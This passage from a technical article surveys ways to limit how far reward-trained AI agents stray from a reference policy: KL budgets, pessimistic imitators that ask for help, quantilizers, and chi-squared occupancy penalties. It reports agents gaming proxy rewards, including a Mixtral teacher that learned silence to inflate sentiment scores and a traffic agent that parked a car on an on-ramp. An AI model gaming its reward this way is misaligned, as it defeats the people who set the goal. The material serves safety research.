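The theorem does not specify the size of Δ, which matters a great deal in practice. Budgets of 10 and 20 nats correspond to about 14 and 29 bits. If a planner and a description of its goal together took one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, the limit would be about 5,500 nats, and the theorem would not apply to an agent with a budget of 20 nats. It would matter for a long-lived agent with a per-step limit, because 5,500 nats spread over a million steps is 0.0055 nats per step.

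The number of extra bits needed could also be well below Δ, which is only an upper limit. If the most plausible models of the demonstrator already contain a planner or a concept of the thing being rewarded, a partner program can reuse those parts and needs fewer extra bits. A good model of intelligent people might well contain both.

### How soon simple new events run out

The theorem is a concern only if new events with short descriptions keep occurring. An agent that loses little reward by waiting can copy the imitator exactly until such an event occurs. By the chain rule, its KL divergence from the imitator up to that point is zero, so it still has its full KL budget when it starts to optimise.

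Proposition 2 shows that simple new events never run out. As time passes, the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the arrival of a particular time step T as the event. This event is new when it happens, and describing it takes about K(T) bits. Some very large numbers have very short descriptions, so there is always a later time step that is simple to describe.

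Powers of two illustrate this. The next power of two after step one million is 2²⁰, and writing the exponent takes 5 bits. The next one after step one trillion is 2⁴⁰, and writing the exponent takes 6 bits. A program also needs code to compute the power of two from its exponent, but the length of that code stays the same.

The proposition doesn't limit how long the agent must wait. Waiting for the next power of two can double the elapsed time, and rarer kinds of simple number may be much further away. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh may never get past the step counts in its training data, so it would need some other kind of novelty, such as a news event or an unfamiliar tool. The result applies most directly to an agent with one long, continuous history.

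### The Mixtral experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. The original Mixtral model wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a small classifier, DistilBERT, scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

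The agent had a single trained layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. The layer adjusted the reference's probabilities for the next token and set the share of the remaining divergence budget to use on that token. During the first half of training, the budget rose gradually from zero to its final value.

This design replaced the constant penalty that Cohen and colleagues had failed to tune. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes an older remedy for the same problem. The program sets a target divergence, then adjusts the penalty coefficient β by up to 2% per update, raising it when the measured divergence is above the target and lowering it when the divergence is below. The lecture also describes a run with β = 0 as healthy, so the 2024 paper's statement that all leading language models are KL-regularised may not hold for later practice.

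Cohen and colleagues did three runs with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four because its agent had learned to collect much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable in a study of what well-optimised agents do, but it leaves only three runs at each budget.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Silence produced a high total reward because the agent received a reward for every exchange and silent exchanges are short. For example, if an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and a silent one takes 10, an episode has room for 6 ordinary exchanges, with a total reward of at most 6, or 25 silent ones, with a total reward of 12.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges.

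A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee silence. The agent still used almost all of the budget to move towards empty replies, with moderate success. At both budgets, a large part of the divergence came in the first few replies, as one would expect when an agent only has to diverge once to switch modes.

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Even with this lower average, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of each episode came after the switch.

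An automated judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named policy won.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The 95% margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points, so the ordering is clear. GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by later standards, but even a weak judge can tell that a silent teacher is worse than a talking one.

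### What the experiment tests

The argument behind Theorem 1 has four premises:

- A Bayesian imitator gives some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take.
- An agent trained on reward can find those actions and make them common.
- Policies that come close to maximising reward have short descriptions.
- The imitator is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour, above all in new situations.

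The experiment supports the second premise most directly. It does not test the third, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Silence was simple and probably close to optimal for this reward, but its optimality was not the reason it was simple. A habit of writing nothing differs from a short program that plans how to achieve a complicated goal.

Evidence for the first premise is indirect, because nobody knows how often the people behind Mixtral's training data would behave like this agent. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to raise an event's probability from 1 in 22,000 to 1. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations collected for training would have a teacher who kept saying nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They therefore guess that the agent's divergence from the people is above 10 nats, although its divergence from Mixtral is not.

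That estimate fits an agent that is almost always silent. The 10-nat agent was silent only some of the time, so the inference is weaker. If an agent shows such a pattern in half its episodes, the event bound guarantees a divergence above 10 nats only when the pattern's probability among real conversations is below about one in two billion.

The fourth premise has only partial support. Mixtral readily continued a simple pattern once the agent had started it, but the experiment did not compare familiar situations with new ones. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian imitator, although its training pushes it towards the predictions such an imitator would make. A language model might continue repetitive text for other reasons, in which case the theorem would not explain the drift.

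### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but changing the reference policy. They show that limiting total variation distance instead would do worse, even with a perfect reference. Their new reference is an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), designed to underestimate the probability of every action.

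This imitator ranks its models by posterior weight. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. At most 1/α models can qualify. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it:

ν_α(a | h) = minimum of ν(a | h) over the top set

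When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose the top set contains three equally weighted models, which assign probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 to asking the father. The ordinary mixture assigns it 0.1, so an agent that always asks the father diverges from the mixture by 2.3 nats. The pessimistic imitator assigns 0 to asking the father, 0.8 to asking the mother and 0.2 to asking the demonstrator for help, so the same agent's divergence from it is infinite.

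The safety guarantee takes one line. If the true demonstrator is in the top set after every history, then ν_α(a | h) ≤ τ(a | h) for every action, because a minimum cannot exceed any of the numbers it covers. Putting a smaller number in the denominator can only raise the log ratio, so

KL(agent || pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent || demonstrator)

Every policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within b nats of the demonstrator, which the triangle inequality could not establish. The event bound from the trusted policy applies again, and the agent cannot do anything the demonstrator would never do, at any finite budget. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

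The true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w(τ), where w(τ) is its prior weight. It can leave only if its posterior weight falls below α. While the demonstrator supplies the data, the expected reciprocal of the posterior weight never exceeds its starting value, 1/w(τ). By Ville's inequality, the probability that the reciprocal ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α/w(τ). With a prior weight of 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true model has at most a 1% chance of ever leaving the top set.

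This argument requires the imitator to learn only from actions the demonstrator chose, as it does in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's version. If the agent's own actions also counted as demonstrations, the agent could choose actions that made the true model look improbable and so remove it from the top set.

In the example of the family that moves, the pessimistic imitator stops exactly where the ordinary mixture is vulnerable. With α = 0.0001, both models are in the top set. On the first day in the new town, model A assigns zero probability to asking the father, and model B assigns zero probability to asking the mother. The minimum probability for each action is therefore zero, so the imitator is certain to ask for help, and one answer shows which model is right.

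### How often it asks

If θₜ is the probability of asking for help at step t, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ (number of actions) · (24/w(τ) + 12) / α³

Because the sum over all time is finite, requests for help must become rarer, but they need not stop. For example, a help probability of t^(−0.4) satisfies the condition and still produces about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

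The bound is also very loose. With two actions, a prior weight of 0.01 and α = 0.001, it is about 4.8 trillion, so the imitator could ask at every step for trillions of steps without exceeding it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda do not know whether the dependence on α³ can be improved. They suggest an initial period in which the demonstrator makes every choice, which usually raises the true model's weight quickly and allows a larger α.

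Their simulation was more encouraging. An imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, with about half a million possible models of the human agent and α = 10⁻¹⁴. At one point, the models in its top set gave one recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator made it with the lowest probability, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, about 4% of the roughly 12,300 times a client wanted a restaurant. With equal prior weights, the theorem's limit for this case is about 10⁵⁰. No clients left, though they would have if their recommendations had clearly stopped matching their tastes. However, the task was tiny, and the simulation guaranteed that the true model was among those the imitator considered.

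Another theorem bounds the imitator's divergence from the demonstrator in a fair environment, meaning one that responds the same way whoever chose the action. As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator acting with help gives each action at most 1 + θₜ times the demonstrator's probability. The log ratio at each step is therefore at most θₜ. The bound on the sum of cubes implies that the total grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step tends to zero, though the total can grow without limit. For the two-action case above, the theorem improves on the obvious bound of ln 2 nats per step only after about 27 trillion steps.

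### The price of pessimism

An agent held close to a pessimistic reference must sometimes decline to act. If no action has positive probability under all the plausible models, every action has probability zero under the reference, and any policy that acts has infinite divergence from it. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent refuse, which requires someone to be available to help when it does. They suggest giving unfinished histories a utility of zero so that the agent acts whenever its KL budget allows.

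If an agent can refuse to act, its action probabilities may add up to less than one, and the sum that defines KL can then be negative. For example, an agent that gives every action half its reference probability scores 0.5 ln 0.5, or about −0.35 nats, at that step. A designer who let the agent continue after getting help would need to prevent such negative terms from offsetting the KL from departures at other steps.

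The most serious assumption is that the true demonstrator is on the list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say that this is unrealistic in many settings, because a computational model never matches a person exactly. They think the method would plausibly still work if the best available approximation gave bad events a low probability, but they do not prove it. Choosing α is also difficult, because it should be well below the true model's prior weight, which the designer does not know.

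Even with a suitable list, nobody can run this imitator at the scale of a language model, because comparing all plausible models of a person after every token is intractable. The 2024 paper contains no experiment with a pessimistic reference. A small group of separately trained models could stand in for the top set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. Models trained on the same data in the same way could easily make the same mistake, and taking their minimum would not remove it.

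### Related work and objections

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues later applied pessimism to predicting harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025), they bound the probability that a proposed action causes harm by searching for hypotheses that are both cautious and plausible. This method needs data that are informative about harm, but no demonstrator to imitate. Turning the bounds into working guardrails is still an open problem.

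Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, have the agent consider a large negative reward, −L, possible, even though the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it could lose far more from a new scheme than it could gain. With L = 1,000 and a usual reward of 0.9, a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving −L makes a scheme that otherwise earns 1 unattractive. A safe mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a threshold. Neither proposal is a tractable version of the pessimistic imitator.

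Designers who care mainly about performance have a reason to make the reference policy broader instead. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) train robot imitators to cover the range of actions that the demonstrator might have taken, given limited data. This broader policy performs no worse than ordinary imitation at first and improves faster under reinforcement learning. The extra coverage lets the agent find and amplify useful actions that ordinary imitation would have missed, but it could also let the agent amplify harmful ones.

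A poor reference policy can also slow learning or prevent it entirely, as *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows. In simulated control tasks, the problem went away with non-parametric reference policies, which base their predictions directly on the stored demonstrations.

Some readers compared Cohen and colleagues' result to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that make a classifier fail. One reader suggested applying the KL penalty to high-level summaries of a text as well as to its tokens, since a silent teacher might look stranger in a summary than in the tokens. A separate limit on summaries would add something only if it were tighter or used a better reference, because by the data-processing inequality the divergence between summaries cannot exceed the divergence between full histories.

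Another reader objected that imitation stops being useful when people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. A second replied that if designers can generalise from past rewards to a new situation, they can probably generalise from past behaviour too. The first answered that reward generalises further, because people can recognise a cure for malaria or a won game of chess even when they would never have thought of the steps to it. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection, and aim for performance that is somewhat better than human and not catastrophic. If a pessimistic imitator met an unfamiliar step towards a cure, it would ask its demonstrators what they would do, and they might not know.

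## Other measures of deviation from a reference policy

The pessimistic imitator replaces the reference policy but keeps the KL limit. Designers can instead replace KL with another measure of deviation from the original reference policy, such as total variation distance, a cap on probability ratios, or the chi-squared divergence. Each can apply to single actions, whole histories, or the states an agent visits.

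### One choice under four limits

Suppose a customer-service agent chooses among four replies to a complaint, and its reward is a prediction of how pleased the customer will be. The reference policy is the behaviour of experienced staff, who occasionally flatter a customer but never promise a refund the company won't pay.

The chi-squared divergence of the agent from the reference is

χ²(agent || reference) = Σ (π − ρ)²/ρ

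which equals the agent's average of the ratio π/ρ, minus 1. A ratio cap is simpler. It requires π ≤ Cρ for every reply, so that nothing becomes more than C times as likely.

The table shows the reward-maximising policy under each limit. With a cap of 10, that policy has a KL divergence of ln 10 (2.30 nats) and a chi-squared divergence of 9, so the table uses these values as the KL and chi-squared limits. Its total variation distance is 0.9, but the table uses a much stricter limit of 0.1.

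| Reply | Reward | Reference | Total variation ≤ 0.1 | KL ≤ 2.30 | Chi-squared ≤ 9 | Ratio ≤ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.469 | 0.220 | 0 |
| Careful | 1 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.711 | 0.990 |
| Flattery | 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.430 | 0.070 | 0.010 |
| False promise | 20 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total variation is the only measure here that allows the false promise. The other three rule it out but allow very different amounts of flattery, which rises from 0.1% of replies to 43%, 7% or 1%, depending on the measure. Under the KL limit, the agent hardly increases the careful replies because flattery receives ten times as much reward.

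A ratio cap of C implies a KL divergence of at most ln C and a chi-squared divergence of at most C − 1. A chi-squared limit of X implies a KL divergence of at most ln(1 + X), because the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. A KL limit does not imply a limit on the chi-squared divergence or the ratio, and a chi-squared limit does not imply a ratio cap.

### Total variation distance

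Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent maximising expected utility within a total variation limit raises the probability of an action only if that action is optimal, meaning that no other action leads to higher expected utility. This holds even when the reference is the trusted policy itself rather than an imitation of it.

To see why, suppose the agent had raised the probability of a reply that was not the best one, and then moved a little of that extra probability to the best reply. Taking it from the first reply brings the agent closer to the reference, and adding it to the best reply moves the agent away by no more than the same amount. The new policy therefore still meets the limit and earns more reward, so the old one was not optimal. Total variation distance treats probability moved to a slightly unusual reply the same as probability moved to one the reference policy would essentially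 never give, so the agent has no reason to settle for the former. If designers fear that reward-optimal behaviour is the dangerous kind, putting all the added probability on the best reply is the worst way for the agent to use the deviation it is allowed.

The published theorem covers every later decision as well, but the argument works only for the first. Suppose an agent can end a conversation for a reward of 10 or continue it, with equal probability under the reference policy, and that continuing leads to one of three equally likely replies worth 0, 1 and 2. With a limit of 0.1, the best policy moves 0.1 of probability from the reply worth 0 to ending the conversation. Among the conversations that continue, the probability of the reply worth 1 rises from 33% to 42%, even though the reply worth 2 is better. Over all conversations, however, the probability of the reply worth 1 does not change.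 The warning still holds because only the best outcome, ending the conversation, becomes more common.

A total variation limit of one in a million would protect against rare disasters, but the agent could then differ from the reference policy in only about one episode in a million, so it could improve on that policy by almost nothing.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that satisfies a ratio cap. It ranks the reference policy's options by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction f, keeping their relative probabilities under the reference (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The last column of the table above shows a quantilizer with f = 0.1.

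Restricting the choice to the top fraction f multiplies the probability of each remaining option by 1/f. The agent's expected loss is therefore at most 1/f times the reference policy's for any nonnegative loss function, including one that nobody has specified or anticipated. Conversely, if this bound holds for every nonnegative loss function, the agent can choose no option with more than 1/f times its reference probability. This follows from applying the bound to a loss of 1 for that option and 0 for all others.

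Quantilizers earn the highest expected utility of any policy with this guarantee. The probability of each option is capped, so the best policy gives the highest-ranked option as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the next, until the probabilities sum to one. Best-of-100 sampling has the same cap as a quantilizer with f = 0.01, but its replies rank on average at the 99th percentile of the reference's replies, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer's.

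If an event has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, its probability under a quantilizer with f = 0.01 is at most one in ten thousand. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. A policy constrained only by the same KL limit can make that event happen 38% of the time.

The cap is also easy to enforce, since a program needs only samples from the reference and not their probabilities. The program can draw N options from the reference, rank them, and choose one at random from the best fN. Each draw has at most a 1/(fN) chance of being chosen, and on average Nq of the draws fall in an event that has probability q under the reference, so the event happens with probability at most q/f.

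A ratio cap gives a usable, though not strong, bound even when the reference is an imitator trained in the ordinary way. If KL(demonstrator || imitator) is at most 0.001 nats per episode, the imitator does something the demonstrator never does with probability at most 0.1%. A quantilizer with f = 0.01 can raise this probability to at most 10%, while a KL limit of 4.6 nats alone would allow about 75%.

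MIRI also considers the objection that an agent aiming for a good result instead of the best one might build a maximiser, because maximising is an effective way to get a good result. A quantilizer would rarely do this if the reference policy rarely does.

### Where quantilizers fall short

If the people whose behavior the reference policy imitates cause a disaster in one of every thousand episodes, a quantilizer with f = 0.01 may cause one in every ten episodes. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives an intuition for when the method should work: a teacher may forget to include some possible failures in the reward function, but should not leave out mistakes they often make.

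MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and long action sequences cause problems more generally. If the agent quantilizes each decision separately, the 1/f caps on how much it can raise an action's probability multiply. Two decisions with f = 0.01 can make an event 10,000 times as likely as under the reference policy, and three can make a one-in-a-million event certain.

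If the agent instead quantilizes whole plans, the ratio cap stays at 100, but the agent can gain less. Suppose a task consists of 100 independent decisions, and the reference makes each one well half the time. The best 1% of its episodes contain about 63 good decisions on average, although an unrestricted agent could make all 100. A KL limit of 4.6 nats would raise the average only to about 65. In tasks like this, where the benefit is spread over many decisions, the ratio cap performs almost as well as the KL limit and protects much better against rare events.

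The cap is a much greater drawback when the useful behaviour is rare. If the reference would write a working cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with f = 0.01 would do so at most once in ten million. A KL limit of the same size would allow it in a quarter of attempts. No limit based only on probabilities can allow a brilliant idea while blocking a disastrous one if the reference is equally unlikely to produce either.

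Ranking whole plans also requires very many samples if good plans are rare. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design people could build.

### Correlated proxies and occupancy measures

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure deviation by where an agent spends its time. Like many textbooks, they work with states instead of full histories. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a:

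μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ]

The indicator 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If an episode ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, μ is the distribution of the final state and action. A policy's average reward under μ is (1 − γ) times its return.

Laidlaw and colleagues use this distribution to define reward hacking. A proxy reward is r-correlated with the true reward if their correlation is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Requiring positive correlation excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. An earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy turned out to allow only rescaled versions of the true reward, whereas r-correlation allows a proxy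 to be arbitrarily wrong on states and actions that the reference policy never visits.

A learned proxy reward can meet the correlation condition. If its mean squared error on the reference policy's states and actions is at most ε times the variance of the true reward there, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε.

### The chi-squared bound

Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference's occupancy measure. Their theorem states that

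(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in proxy reward)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where both gains are relative to the reference and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. The agent must visit only states and actions that the reference sometimes visits.

The proof rescales the true reward and the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, giving Z and Z̃ respectively. The part of the proxy uncorrelated with the true reward, Z̃ − rZ, has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the distribution can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The agent's average of Z̃ − rZ is therefore at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

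For example, suppose r = 0.8 and χ² = 1. The bound guarantees a gain in true reward only if the proxy rises by more than 0.6 standard deviations. If the proxy rises by 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.375 standard deviations. The largest gain the bound can guarantee at χ² = 1 is smaller for worse proxies, despite the factor 1/r. It is 0.5 standard deviations for r = 0.8 and 0.27 for r = 0.5.

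Cauchy–Schwarz requires only a finite variance, so a chi-squared limit bounds the average reward even for some heavy-tailed rewards where no KL limit does. If the reward under the reference policy exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, its variance is 0.75, and a chi-squared limit of 1 lets the average rise by at most 0.87.

The theorem does not guarantee that improvement is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. The theorem also cannot guarantee an improvement that depends on useful behaviour the reference policy never shows.

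### Experiments with five environments

Applying the bound means subtracting λ√χ² from the proxy reward, with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²). Occupancy measures can't be calculated directly in a large environment, so a second network, a discriminator, learns to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures.

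The test environments had these proxies:

- Traffic control: average speed instead of commute time. An agent trained only on speed parked a car on the on-ramp, which kept the motorway fast and left everyone behind it waiting.
- Pandemic control: a reward that omitted the political cost of some lockdown decisions.
- Blood glucose control: a reward that emphasised the price of insulin over the patient's health.
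- Language-model training: scores from a 70-million-parameter reward model, with an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward.
- Tomato watering: a small grid where standing in a sprinkler made every plant look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better), with traffic and glucose scores in thousands. For each kind of penalty, it shows the coefficient that gave the best result.

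| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
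| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Penalizing states and actions together worked better than penalizing actions alone in all four environments where the two penalties differ. The gap was largest in the glucose environment, where action penalties did no better than the reference policy and the state-action penalty did nearly as well as training on the true reward. State-only penalties were less consistent, and the chi-squared version did worse in traffic than the action penalty. Chi-squared penalties usually matched or beat KL penalties, but a KL penalty on states gave the best result in the pandemic environment.

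For the language model, the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is small. Chi-squared's clearer advantage was stability. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' replies with the reference's, the chi-squared models won 52% to 54% of comparisons in every run. The KL models won between 12% and 54%, because one run ended in reward hacking.

Choosing the best coefficient required the true reward, which a designer would not have. In traffic, the best setting for the chi-squared penalty on states and actions scored −1.15, but a coefficient a quarter as large scored −54.35. A coefficient of σ̃ is safe in theory for any correlation, but no policy can raise the proxy by more than σ̃√χ², so this setting gives the agent no reason to leave the reference. In practice, the agents left the reference anyway. They improved on it in traffic and tomato watering, but scored −113.3 in glucose, where the reference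 scored −72.6. An exact optimiser would not have done worse than the reference, so the estimated divergence or the training must have been inaccurate.

### Small changes in action, large changes in state

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a small change in an agent's actions can lead to very different states. For example, if a glucose controller gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, its actions stay close to the reference, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

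Almost any penalty on the average per-step divergence from the reference policy can provably fail. For every correlation below 1 between the proxy and true rewards, there is an environment in which some policy beats the reference on the penalised objective but earns less true reward.

A simplified version of their construction shows the mechanism. Let the discount factor γ be 0.99. A robot starts in a room and never returns once it leaves. At each step in the room, it leaves with probability 0.01 under the reference policy and 0.02 under the agent's policy. The divergence is 0.0039 nats per step while the robot is in the room, and the discounted average over all steps is 0.0013. Even so, the discounted share of time in the room falls from 50% to 34%. If the true reward comes from being in the room and the proxy reward from being outside, the agent's proxy reward rises while its true reward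 falls. In the full construction, the two rewards agree in other states, which keeps their correlation positive.

This does not contradict the bounds on whole histories, because those bounds use the total divergence rather than the average. The discounted total here is 100 times the average, or 0.13 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability can change by more than 0.26, and the actual change is 0.17. If γ moves closer to 1 and both leaving probabilities shrink in proportion to 1 − γ, the average approaches zero but the total stays near 0.13 nats.

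The final state and action are part of the history, so by the data-processing inequality the KL divergence between occupancy measures cannot exceed the discounted history divergence. The two are equal if the environment is deterministic and each state can be reached by only one sequence of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this and note that these conditions hold for a language model writing a single reply, where the state is the text so far.

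Two policies can also have the same occupancy measure but very different distributions over histories. Suppose one clerk tosses a fair coin for each of 100 payments and approves the payment if the coin lands heads, while another tosses a fair coin once and approves all the payments on heads or none on tails. If the state does not record earlier decisions, both clerks have the same occupancy measure, but the history divergence of the second from the first is 99 ln 2, or about 69 nats.

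The chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures can also be small when an agent causes brief disasters much more often than the reference policy does. Suppose episodes last 10,000 steps and the reference policy causes a one-step disaster in 1% of them. An agent that causes the disaster in every episode spends only one step in 10,000 on it. This adds about 0.01 to the chi-squared divergence, unless later states show that the disaster happened. The same change makes the KL divergence between the distributions over histories at least 4.6 nats.

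### What each measure guarantees and requires

In the table, p is an event's probability under the agent, q is its probability under the reference, and C is the chi-squared limit. In the last row, p and q are shares of time instead.

| Limit | Guarantee | Over several steps | What a designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation ≤ c | p ≤ q + c | The sum of average per-step distances is an upper bound | Both policies' probabilities for whole histories |
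| KL ≤ B | p ≤ (B + ln 2)/ln(1/q) | Average per-step terms add exactly | Both policies' action probabilities on the agent's histories |
| Ratio ≤ 1/f | p ≤ q/f | Per-step caps multiply | Samples from the reference, if the agent is a quantilizer |
| Chi-squared on histories ≤ C | p ≤ q + √(q(1 − q)C) | Per-step limits on 1 + χ² multiply | Both policies' action probabilities, including on rare histories |
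| Chi-squared on occupancy ≤ C | The same formula, for shares of time | No per-step sum | The states and actions both policies visit in the actual environment |

If an event has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, a ratio cap of 100 allows the agent to raise that probability to 0.01%. The corresponding chi-squared limit on histories, 99, allows 1%, and the corresponding KL limit allows 38%.

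KL is the easiest to monitor during ordinary training because it is a sum of terms that can be computed without a model of the environment. A ratio cap is hard to check for an agent trained in the usual way, since a single unsampled history could violate it. Designers would have to build the cap into how the agent chooses actions. Chi-squared estimates have a milder form of the same problem, because a few rare histories with very large ratios can dominate them.

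Estimating occupancy measures requires running both policies, which may be unsafe if the agent is untested. But occupancy measures reflect any response of the environment to the policy itself, which action probabilities do not reflect. Using an occupancy limit to guarantee something about the true reward also requires the correlation r, which can only be estimated with at least a sample of true rewards from the reference policy's behaviour.
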